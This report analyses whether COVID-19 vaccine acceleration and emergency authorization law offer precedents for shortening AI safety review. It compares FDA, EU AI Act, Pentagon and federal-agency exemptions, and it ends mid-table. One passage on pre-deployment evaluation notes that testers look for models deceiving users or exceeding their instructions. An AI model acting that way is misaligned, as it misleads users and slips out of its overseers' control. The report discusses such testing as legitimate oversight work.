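# Operation Warp Speed and emergency use authorization as precedents for shortened AI safety review

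## Operation Warp Speed, emergency use authorization and the question about AI

Operation Warp Speed was the United States programme that funded and coordinated the development, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines. The government announced it on 15 May 2020. Seven months later Americans were receiving vaccines that had gone from the laboratory to the public faster than any before them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of medicines, had not yet licensed these vaccines but allowed their use through an emergency use authorization (EUA), a temporary permission to use an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency.

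Governments have since begun to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities before companies release them. A pandemic, a war or a similar crisis could give officials a reason to use such a model before testing is finished. The vaccines of 2020 offer a precedent, but the lesson to draw from them depends on which parts of the process went faster and why those parts had been slow before.

### How a vaccine ordinarily reaches the public

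Scientists choose a part of the virus or bacterium for the immune system to recognise and build a candidate vaccine around it. They test the candidate in cells and animals to see whether it provokes an immune response and looks safe enough for people. According to the FDA's *Vaccine Development*, the developer must then send the agency the results and details of how it makes the product, and the agency decides whether human trials may start.

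Vaccine trials normally have three phases. In phase 1, researchers test increasing doses on 20 to 100 generally healthy volunteers, looking mainly for adverse reactions. In phase 2, they give various doses to hundreds of people of differing health and background and compare them with a control group to learn about common short-term side effects and the strength of the immune response. Phase 3 usually involves thousands of people. Researchers compare cases of disease among those who received the vaccine and those who received a placebo or other control, which shows whether the vaccine prevents illness as well as producing antibodies. With this many participants, less common side effects also begin to appear.

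While the trials run, the FDA examines the factory. Manufacturers make vaccines in batches, called lots, and must show that one lot matches the next. The company then applies for a biologics licence, which is full approval for a vaccine. The FDA says the application may run to hundreds of thousands of pages. A team that includes physicians, statisticians, chemists and factory inspectors reviews it. Sometimes a committee of outside experts discusses the data in public, but the agency does not have to follow its advice. Even after licensing, the company cannot ship a lot until the FDA releases it. The agency also keeps collecting reports of harm, because a rare reaction can fail to appear in a trial of thousands of people.

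The whole path typically takes 10 to 15 years, and more than 65 percent of candidates fail along the way, according to an MIT study cited in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. The regulator's review explains only part of that time. Because failure is so common, a company has good reason to wait for one result before it pays for the next step, and few would build a large factory for a product that will probably never sell. Phase 3 also takes time because researchers must wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Some of the waiting therefore produces knowledge about safety while some only saves money, and it can be hard to tell from outside which is which.

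### What the United States did in 2020

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense, targeted the delays in vaccine development that exist to save money. Its goal, as GAO reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The programme backed six candidates built on different technologies to spread the risk of failure. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed roughly $13 billion, part of which paid for at-risk manufacturing. This means making a product in bulk before anyone knows whether it works, so that a failure wastes money but does not compromise safety. The first doses arrived on time, but production fell behind the goal, and companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. The power to approve a vaccine stayed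 with the FDA, whose commissioner, Stephen Hahn, insisted on a clear separation between the agency and the programme.

Congress created the EUA in the Project BioShield Act of 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, and had bioterrorism in mind more than natural disease, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's history *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*. Once the health secretary has declared that an emergency warrants it, the FDA may permit a product that "may be effective" and whose likely benefits outweigh its risks, a looser standard than full approval requires. The agency issued 22 EUAs for the 2009 flu pandemic and well over 400 for COVID-19 by the autumn of 2021. Before 2020 it had never issued one for a brand-new vaccine. Because vaccines are given to healthy people, the FDA promised a stricter review for them, which became known as "EUA plus". It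 also expected every vaccine with an EUA to go on to a full licence, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine received one in August 2021.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Laboratory and animal research on vaccines begins, after the first US cases | GAO |
| February 2020 | Health secretary Alex Azar declares an emergency that allows EUAs for diagnostic tests | FDLI |
| By the end of March 2020 | The first clinical trials start | GAO |
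| 15 May 2020 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed | GAO |
| 11 December 2020 | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | FDLI |
| 14 December 2020 | The first Americans receive it outside a trial | GAO |
| 18 December 2020 | The FDA authorizes the Moderna vaccine | FDLI |

Phase 3 trials ran through the summer and autumn, and on 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech announced positive early results. Operation Warp Speed had placed a large advance order for Pfizer's doses but had not given the company development money, so the programme was not solely responsible for the fastest vaccine.

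### Three meanings of "compressed review"

People who talk of compressing a safety review may have quite different things in mind.

*Overlapped steps* means doing in parallel what developers normally do in sequence, without leaving out any tests. The clearest example is starting large-scale production while the trials were still running. Some companies also combined trial phases or ran certain animal studies alongside human ones. This was mostly an extension of existing practice, since trial phases often overlap in ordinary times, and GAO found that every company in the programme still gathered safety and antibody data from a small group before moving to a large trial. Some companies also relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology, which fits the definition less well because an inference may have replaced a new test. How much that matters depends on how similar the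 two vaccines are.

A *lowered threshold* means permitting use on less evidence than the rules normally require. In the spring of 2020, the FDA issued an emergency use authorization (EUA) for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, to treat COVID-19 patients, days after President Trump had publicly endorsed it. Officials examined the drug first but accepted weaker evidence than they would have in a normal year. The agency withdrew the authorization a few months later.

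*Skipped review* means permitting use before anyone independent has examined the evidence. Also in the spring of 2020, the FDA faced a shortage of tests and issued "umbrella" authorizations for whole categories of them, including antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. Manufacturers could sell a test before the agency had evaluated it. According to FDLI, the policy ended on 21 July 2020, when the FDA announced it would go back to judging antibody tests one at a time.

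For the vaccines, steps overlapped and the threshold for authorization was somewhat lower. The two authorizations of December 2020 rested on trials that showed about 95 percent efficacy, but volunteers had been observed for only about two months after their second dose. FDA staff still reviewed the trial data before the public received any injections. The vaccines are therefore a precedent for a more careful process than the one used for the antibody tests, which were released without any outside check.

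### What reviewing an AI model consists of in late 2026

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it or puts it to use. The developer's own staff do most of this work. They give the model tasks from fields where misuse would do great damage, such as breaking into computer systems or handling dangerous pathogens. They also look for bad conduct by the model itself, such as deceiving users or exceeding its instructions. Staff then compare the results with limits usually set by the company itself, and add safeguards if needed, before the company decides whether to release the model.

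Much of the testing tries to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A researcher can, for example, give two groups the same task and let only one use the model. The methods are still unsettled. On 24 November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* and asked the public to comment. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term the Trump administration now favours.) Vaccine developers, by contrast, have had an agreed sequence of trials for decades.

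Outside testers provide a further check. The main one in the US government is a centre at NIST, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre tests models both before and after release. Developers may give it a version with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the model can do without them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The centre's independence has come into dispute. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press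 report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under a voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have also agreed to hire a private auditor each by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

A separate federal scheme covers AI models' hacking ability. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers who take part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Writing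 for the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, Mingyan Liu objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same official sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Outsiders could not judge the rest of the scheme either, because the administration settled the details in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026), had not published them as of 10 September.

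Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Providers carry out this check themselves for many such systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also evaluate them for serious risks under the act. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk.

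The United States has no licensing body for AI comparable to the FDA. Trump's order expressly withholds authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A vaccine maker who sells without permission breaks the law, but an AI developer needs no federal licence to release a model that no outsider has seen, even when there is no emergency. Shortening AI review in the United States would therefore mostly mean that officials gave up some of their 30 days or pressed a company to cut its own tests short. In Europe, where developers have binding duties, it could mean a waiver, in which an official excuses someone from a rule in a particular case.

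### Two questions

Whether a crisis would lead governments to shorten AI review may depend largely on the kind of crisis. If AI caused the emergency, officials might well demand more testing. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the administration had finalized its hacking tests by 3 August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The timing could reflect a reaction to the breaches, but it is equally consistent with the 60-day deadline set by the June order, which ran out on 1 August. In a pandemic or a war, AI would look more like part of the remedy, and governments would probably face pressure to move faster. The June order already declares an aim of seeing the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats".

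Even if a government is likely to shorten a review, doing so could easily be a mistake. A shorter review does more good than harm only if the delay it avoids would have done more damage than the faults a longer review would have caught. The harm from delay was plain in 2020, and the United States had recorded about 449,000 COVID-19 deaths by early February 2021. The value of releasing an AI model a few weeks earlier depends on what the model could do about the crisis and whether anyone could put it to use in time.

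Early release can also make it harder to collect evidence. In the late 1980s, when officials proposed giving AIDS patients the unapproved drug DDI outside clinical trials, some of their colleagues feared that too few people would volunteer for the trials that could show whether it worked. Overlapping the steps largely avoids this problem, because every test still takes place. A government that skips review learns about a product's faults from the people already using it.

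## What the law allows in an emergency, for medicines and for AI

The FDA issues every emergency use authorization under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018) explains that the section lets officials set aside the usual requirement for FDA approval after making several decisions, each with its own legal test. Some AI rules in Europe and the United States also have emergency exemptions, but these are much shorter than section 564 and relax different requirements.

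### From a threat to an authorization

The process begins with a formal finding that a threat exists. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* lets three cabinet secretaries make this finding. The secretary of homeland security can find a heightened risk of an attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The secretary of defense can find a similar risk to American forces. The health secretary can find that there is a public health emergency involving such an agent, or a disease that may come from one, if the emergency could affect national security or the health and security of Americans living abroad. Since 2013 the government has also been able to rely on an existing finding that a particular agent is a "material threat", a category from the law on the national stockpile.

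None of these findings requires an actual outbreak or attack, because a "significant potential" for an emergency is enough. The law is stricter about the kinds of threat, so a cyberattack or a financial collapse would not qualify, however serious. Officials have nevertheless interpreted the wording broadly. In 2017 Congress extended the military route to other agents that pose an imminent, life-threatening and specific risk to troops. A year later the government counted firearms and explosives as agents when it used that route for freeze-dried plasma to treat bleeding.

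The health secretary then decides whether to declare that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations, and must publish any declaration in the Federal Register. A declaration allows the FDA to authorize products but does not itself authorize any. Until 2013, a declaration expired after a year unless the secretary renewed it. Congress removed that limit, and a declaration now lasts until the secretary finds that the circumstances have ceased or the product's approval status changes.

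Officials judge the product itself only at this point. The act gives the decision to the health secretary, who has delegated it to the FDA. As far as circumstances permit, the agency consults the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the health department's preparedness office. It must conclude that the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, which is rarely in doubt in a pandemic.

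To authorize a product in an emergency, the FDA needs only a reasonable belief that it "may be effective", whereas full approval of a drug requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. Section 564 requires the FDA to consider such studies "if available", so the agency could lawfully authorize a product without a controlled trial. The act sets no minimum number of volunteers or length of observation.

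The FDA must also reasonably believe that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. This balance depends heavily on the disease, so the same limited evidence might justify a drug for people who are likely to die without it, but not for people with a mild illness.

The last main test is that there is no "adequate, approved, and available" alternative. An alternative must meet all three conditions to block an authorization, so an approved drug that has run out does not block one. Neither does a rival product that has only an emergency authorization, so the FDA could authorize Moderna's vaccine a week after Pfizer-BioNTech's.

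### Conditions, changes and withdrawal

An authorization comes with conditions. For an unapproved product, the FDA must, as far as practicable, ensure that health workers and recipients know it is for emergency use, what its significant benefits and risks are, and how much about these is unknown. Recipients must also learn that they may refuse it, what could happen if they do, and what alternatives they have. The FDA must arrange for monitoring and reporting of harm, and manufacturers must keep records that the government can inspect.

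The FDA can also restrict advertising and limit who may distribute the product, who may administer it and to which patients. It can require someone to collect and analyse data on safety and effectiveness. But the same part of the act lets the agency waive or limit its rules on good manufacturing practice, which are meant to keep factories clean and batches consistent. An emergency authorization can therefore relax the checks on production as well as the requirements for evidence from patients.

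Legally, using a product under an emergency use authorization does not count as a clinical investigation, so doctors can treat patients without enrolling them in a trial. This is much faster, but it does not produce a control group that could show whether the product works.

The FDA must review each authorization periodically, including the product's progress towards full approval. It may revise or revoke the authorization if the emergency has ended, if the product no longer meets the tests for authorization, or if this is needed to protect public health or safety. Because the act uses the word "may", the agency does not have to withdraw a product even when later evidence is unfavorable. If an unapproved product has been in use for more than a year, the health secretary must explain to its sponsor in writing what is still preventing approval. When an authorization ends, a patient who has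 begun treatment can continue if the attending physician finds it necessary.

The agency must publish a notice of every authorization and revocation with its reasons. A December 2022 amendment requires it to put these notices on its website as well as in the Federal Register, and makes it easier to release summaries of a company's data. The act commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which makes them very difficult to challenge in court. Publication is therefore more important, because critics can dispute the reasons in public even though a judge is unlikely to weigh the evidence again. The Code records no later amendment, and the opening of section 564 has the same wording in the U.S. Code as printed in September 2025.

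### Sparse use before 2020

Congress passed the first version of section 564 in November 2003, and it covered only military emergencies. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 extended it to domestic and public health emergencies. Without that change, the FDA could not have used it for civilians in 2020.

The first emergency use authorization, in January 2005, followed a lawsuit in which a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from requiring troops to take the anthrax vaccine, because the FDA had not properly completed its approval for inhaled anthrax. Although there had been no new attack, the Pentagon then found a significant potential for a military emergency, and the FDA authorized the vaccine for that use on condition that troops could refuse it. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, so the decision addressed an incomplete approval for an old product and showed little about how the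 FDA would treat a new one.

In the 2009 flu pandemic the FDA used the power on a larger scale, for diagnostic tests, respirators and antiviral drugs. One of the drugs, peramivir, had no approval of any kind, but doctors could give it by drip to hospital patients for whom other treatments had failed or were unsuitable. The pandemic vaccines did not need section 564, because the FDA licensed them as new strains of existing flu vaccines. Over the following decade the agency authorized mostly diagnostic tests, for diseases such as Ebola and Zika. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had experience with tests and a few drugs but had never had to decide how much evidence to require for a new vaccine meant for almost everyone.

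### Who bears the cost of harm

Section 564 does not cover who pays if an authorized product injures someone. Congress addressed this in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of December 2005, which lets the health secretary issue a separate declaration covering particular products for a particular threat and period. The companies that make and distribute those products, and the people who prescribe and administer them, are then immune from almost all lawsuits over harm from the products, in both state and federal courts.

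The main exception is for willful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. A claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than in most civil cases, and must sue in the federal court in Washington. Everyone else can apply to a government compensation fund, generally within a year of receiving the product. The health secretary issued the COVID-19 declaration on 10 March 2020, according to a presidential memorandum reprinted in the U.S. Code. The first vaccine trial began days later.

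The case for such a shield is fairly strong. When a government asks companies to supply a product on less evidence than usual, they face more uncertainty about harm, and some would refuse if each injury could lead to a lawsuit. But fear of lawsuits also helps make companies careful. The PREP Act removes most of that fear just when the evidence is weakest, so safety depends more on the FDA's judgement and on later monitoring. People with serious injuries also have to rely on a fund whose decisions they cannot easily challenge in court.

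### The EU's exemption for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its use falls in a listed field such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. A high-risk system must normally pass a conformity assessment before it is sold or used, but Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, authorize a specific system while the assessment is still under way.

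An authorization requires a justified request and exceptional reasons, which can concern public security, people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. This list is broader than the one in section 564 and could cover a war, a flood or an attack on the power grid as well as a pandemic. The authorization applies only in the country that grants it and for a limited period, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

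In *Recital 130* of the act's preamble, available on the European Commission's website, the EU's legislators justified the exemption on the grounds that quick access to new technology may be crucial for health, safety and society as a whole. They described it as covering systems "which have not undergone a conformity assessment". Someone who read only the recital could easily conclude that Europe would allow the use of unchecked AI during a crisis.

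Article 46 is stricter than Section 564, which allows a product to be used on less evidence that it works. Under Article 46, the authority may grant the exemption only if it concludes that the system complies with the act's substantive requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things. The standard stays the same, and the only change is that use can begin before the formal procedure ends.

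This is hard to apply because the authority must conclude that a system meets the requirements before the provider has finished the assessment that would show it does. The article does not specify what evidence the authority needs. A cautious authority might test the system itself or refuse nearly every request, while a hurried one might accept the provider's documents without checking them. That would lower the threshold in practice, even though the legal standard had not changed.

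The exemption could bring more outside scrutiny than the normal route. Among the listed fields, only biometric systems can currently need an assessment by an outside body, and providers in the other fields check their own systems. If one of those providers wants to use the emergency exemption before finishing its check, a public authority must agree that the system complies. A provider in a hurry might therefore complete the self-assessment quickly instead of asking for an exemption.

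In an urgent situation, such as a specific and imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorization if they request it during or soon after the use, so review is skipped, at least for a time. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system has produced. This safeguard is useful when the output is a list of possible suspects from a face recognition system, but it does little for someone the police have already arrested or a town that has already evacuated.

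The European Commission and other member states can challenge a national authorization. The authority must inform them of it, though it may withhold sensitive operational data about law enforcement activities. If nobody objects within 15 days, the authorization counts as justified. If a member state objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission consults the country and the companies concerned, then decides whether the authorization must be withdrawn. Article 46 does not require public notice.

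Several kinds of AI fall outside this exemption. For AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, only the emergency provisions of those laws apply. An AI tool that diagnoses a new infection from lung scans would probably need an exemption under the medical device rules, so Article 46 would matter less in a pandemic than its wording on life and health suggests. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 46 also covers AI systems but not the general-purpose models they are built on, so it does not allow any authority to excuse the developer of a frontier model from evaluating it for serious risks.

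### An exemption from duties that do not yet apply

Article 46 took effect on 2 August 2026, but most of the duties it offers relief from did not, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them days earlier. The rules for the listed fields will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay covers the rules that define high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and their providers' duties. It does not change the wording of Article 46.

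Until then, a company can sell AI for, say, managing a power grid without a conformity assessment under the act, even without an emergency. Other laws still apply, as do the act's bans on certain practices. The legislators cited administrative reasons for the delay, not a crisis: technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. Yet the delay lets far more systems go without review than Article 46 probably ever would.

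It could also have lasting effects. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same type and model. If a company introduced a system during an emergency in early 2027, its customers could therefore keep using it for years without an assessment. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

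The omnibus has also made it less clear who would decide on some exemptions. It gives the European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and systems that police forces provide. Article 46 still refers to national authorities and to the territory of a single country. The AI Office has many of the powers of a market surveillance authority, but the text does not state whether it can grant an emergency exemption. A company with a crisis tool built on its own model might first be delayed by a dispute over where to apply.

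### Autonomous weapons and urgent military need

In the United States, the clearest emergency exemption for AI is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator once activated. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the original in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department published a major revision in January 2023.

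The directive does not ban such weapons, but certain systems must pass a senior review. High-ranking civilian officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether formal development may begin and, later, whether the military may field the weapon. They look for evidence that it will work as intended in realistic conditions, that operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that it will stay within set limits of time and area. Some categories are exempt, such as human-supervised defences that protect a ship from a salvo of missiles.

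Under the 2023 directive, the deputy secretary can waive most of the senior-level review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The legal review must still take place, but lawyers check whether the weapon would comply with the laws of war, not whether its software is reliable. The directive has separate rules on testing, so a waiver does not necessarily put an untested weapon in the field. However, nobody at the senior level then has to confirm that the tests were good enough.

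The waiver has few of the limits that apply to an emergency medicine. The directive does not define an urgent need, set an end date or require a public notice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole carried over from the old text. A defender could fairly answer that a commander facing a new kind of drone attack cannot wait for several offices to finish a review, and that a public notice would inform the enemy. These are good reasons for speed and secrecy but weaker reasons for having no end date, because the department could finish the review after the first weapons were in use, much as Article 46 requires.

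It is not known how often the department has used the waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or the department had granted waivers. Four years later the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

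The waiver may be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, a period that ended on 3 September, and to review it every year thereafter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. A shorter standard review would make the waiver less important because the department would have less review to waive.

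### Federal agencies' own use of AI

Civilian agencies follow different rules for using AI, which the White House Office of Management and Budget set out in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum puts extra requirements on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit or which patients need urgent care. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide for human oversight. People affected by a decision should have a way to appeal.

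An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system and its context and determine in writing that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the budget office, and can revoke one at any time. The agency also publishes a summary.

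The officer can grant a waiver without a declared emergency. A staff shortage or a computer failure could create an impediment to critical operations, and in a pandemic almost any delay at a health agency might count as one. The officer could waive a single requirement, such as an appeals process that would take months to set up, and keep the rest. The memorandum would also let the officer waive testing before deployment, which would mean skipping review.

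The choice of official also matters because chief AI officers are responsible for both promoting AI in their agencies and managing its risks. M-25-21 does not require the separation that the FDA kept from Operation Warp Speed, although waivers must go to the budget office. The memorandum also exempts small pilot projects from the minimum practices under certain conditions. An agency in a hurry could start with a pilot, which might then grow into ordinary use before anyone had done the missing tests.

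M-25-21 applies only to AI that agencies use themselves, and it excludes national security systems. It does not govern whether a company may release a new model to the public.

### The four exemptions compared

| | Section 564 (medicines) | Article 46 (EU, high-risk AI) | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text (weapons) | M-25-21 (federal agencies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual or potential emergency involving listed kinds of agent | Exceptional reasons, such as public security or protection of life | Urgent military need | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
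| Who decides | Health secretary declares, FDA authorizes | National authority, with possible reversal by the Commission | Deputy secretary of defense | The agency's chief AI officer |
| Evidence still required | Reasonable belief that the product may be effective and benefits outweigh risks | Conclusion that the system meets the act's requirements | Legal review | Written assessment of the system and its context |
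| Conditions | Information for recipients, option to refuse, reports of harm, records | Use in one country while the assessment continues | None specific to the waiver | Tracking of the waiver; practices not waived still apply |
| Duration | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes | Limited period during the assessment | No fixed end | No fixed end, but revocable |
| Publication | Public notice with reasons | Notice to the Commission and member states | None required | Report to the budget office and public summary |
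| Liability | Broad immunity under a PREP Act declaration | No special protection | No provision | No provision |

Of the four, Section 564 requires the least evidence that a product works, but it has the most safeguards. Recipients can refuse the product, doctors and manufacturers report harm, and the public can read the reasons for the decision. Article 46 requires more before use and less openness afterwards. The American AI waivers have few conditions before or after use. To copy the vaccine precedent for AI, officials would need to add monitoring and publication duties as well as permission to move faster.

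None of the AI texts protects a developer from lawsuits as the PREP Act protected vaccine makers, although military contractors have some protection under American case law. A developer might therefore refuse to supply an unfinished model even if a government invited it to, or might ask for immunity in return. A new law could grant that immunity, but legislators would have to decide which harms it covered. A faulty AI system could injure people who never chose to use it and do not know that it played a part, whereas a vaccine mainly affects the person who receives it, who can refuse the injection.

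People disagree about whether laws should include emergency exemptions. An exemption written in advance can name the official who decides, set a minimum standard of evidence and require an end date. Without one, ministers in a crisis may improvise or ignore the rule. But a ready-made exemption may make it too easy to act, and officials may stretch its wording, as they did when they counted firearms as agents. Both effects are plausible. The better-drafted exemptions reduce the second risk by making the decision visible and temporary, which the military waiver does not.

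### How much the wording can predict

All four texts give officials a power and let them decide whether and how to use it. A reader of section 564 in January 2020 could tell that the FDA was able to authorize a COVID-19 vaccine, but not whether it would or how much evidence it would require. The same legal standard, "may be effective," applied to hydroxychloroquine in the spring and to the vaccines in December. The vaccines were held to a stricter standard because the FDA chose to demand much more evidence than the statute required.

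There is even less evidence for AI. Article 46 has hardly been tested, because the main duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. The Pentagon does not disclose enough to show how often, if ever, it has used its waiver. Releasing a frontier model to the American public, which may be the most important case, requires no approval, so there is no exemption to examine. Whether officials would hurry a review depends on their incentives, and the best guide to those is how officials have acted under pressure before.

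## Programme records: how the vaccine timetable was shortened

Operation Warp Speed worked largely through contracts, so it left a detailed record of what officials did under pressure. GAO began auditing the programme in July 2020, while the trials were running. For its February 2021 audit, GAO sent the six vaccine companies a questionnaire about each stage of development, interviewed their staff and asked for supporting documents. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), published that April, examined the contracts.

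These audits are strong evidence of who did what and who paid for it, but weaker evidence of how much each step mattered, because nobody can know how the same year would have gone without the programme. GAO also relied on the companies' own descriptions of their shortcuts, which it could not fully confirm from documents for four of the six companies. It did not assess whether the vaccines met the legal standard for authorization.

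### Six candidates on three technologies

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, led the scientific side of the programme, and Gustave Perna, an army general, ran its operations. They wanted candidates with promising early data that could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020. Each company also had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

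The six candidates used three technologies, with two candidates for each. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that gives the body's cells instructions for making the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside an altered cold virus that cannot reproduce. Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GSK put the protein itself into the vaccine. Only this last technology had already produced FDA-licensed vaccines, as Robertson and Wu (2023) note in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*. Developers did not have to grow the coronavirus for any of the three, which saved time and avoided a hazard.

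Backing several candidates at once raises the chance that at least one will work. If each of six candidates has an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that all six fail is 0.7^6, or about 12 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. Trying the same candidates one after another would give the same odds but could take years.

The candidates' risks of failure were not independent. All six targeted the spike protein, so all six would have failed if immunity to that protein did not protect people. If there was a 20 percent chance of such a shared obstacle, each candidate would need a 37.5 percent chance of success without the obstacle to keep its overall chance at 30 percent (0.3 ÷ 0.8). The chance of at least one success would then be 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^6), or about 75 percent, which is 13 points lower than if the risks were independent, even though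 each candidate's overall chance is the same.

Candidates that share a technology can also fail together. Suppose, in addition, that each technology has a 40 percent chance of being unsuitable for this virus, and that a candidate on a suitable technology has a 62.5 percent chance of succeeding, which again keeps each candidate's overall chance at 30 percent. The chance of at least one success is then about 71 percent with two candidates on each of three technologies, compared with about 48 percent with all six on a single technology.

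Real estimates from the period follow the same pattern. In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?*, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues use other economists' estimates for 20 vaccines that were in development when the programme chose its candidates. The four most promising each had a 28.8 percent chance of success, which would give a 74.3 percent chance of at least one success if they were independent. But three of the four used a killed form of the virus, and allowing for this and other shared risks lowered the figure to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA candidate raised it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA candidate's own chance was only 21.6 percent. All 20 vaccines together reached about 87 percent, roughly what the simplest calculation, which treats vaccines as independent, gives for six.

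These probabilities were informed guesses, and one programme's outcome cannot confirm them. The FDA eventually authorized four of the six candidates, more than most people expected.

A portfolio can also make it easier for a regulator to be strict. If the United States had backed only one vaccine, the FDA would have been under great pressure to accept it. With two vaccines authorized by the end of December 2020, the country could wait for better evidence on the others.

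### Purchase contracts and development money

Economists distinguish between "push" funding, which pays a company to try, and "pull" funding, which pays only for success. An advance purchase, in which the government orders doses of a vaccine before it is approved, can work as pull funding.

Pfizer accepted only pull funding from the United States, although its partner BioNTech received development money from the German government. In July 2020 Pfizer agreed to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 per dose. The government would pay as doses arrived, and only after the FDA authorized or licensed the vaccine. If the vaccine had failed, Pfizer would have lost its investment and the government could have ended the agreement at no cost.

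Moderna was a much smaller company and received money at every stage. According to Robertson and Wu, the health department made up to $483 million available for its early trials and later added $472 million for late-stage development. In August 2020 the Department of Defense ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021. The department paid as Moderna reached agreed milestones, whether or not the vaccine had been authorized.

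Moderna's first 100 million doses cost the government more than Pfizer's, up to about $25 each with the development money and the bonus, although their base price was lower. Part of the difference arose because the government took on a risk that Pfizer had carried itself, though the same development work also supported Moderna's later doses.

The other four companies had milestone payments too, as GAO's review of the contracts shows.

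| Company | Technology | First production award, each for 100 million doses | When the government paid | FDA authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
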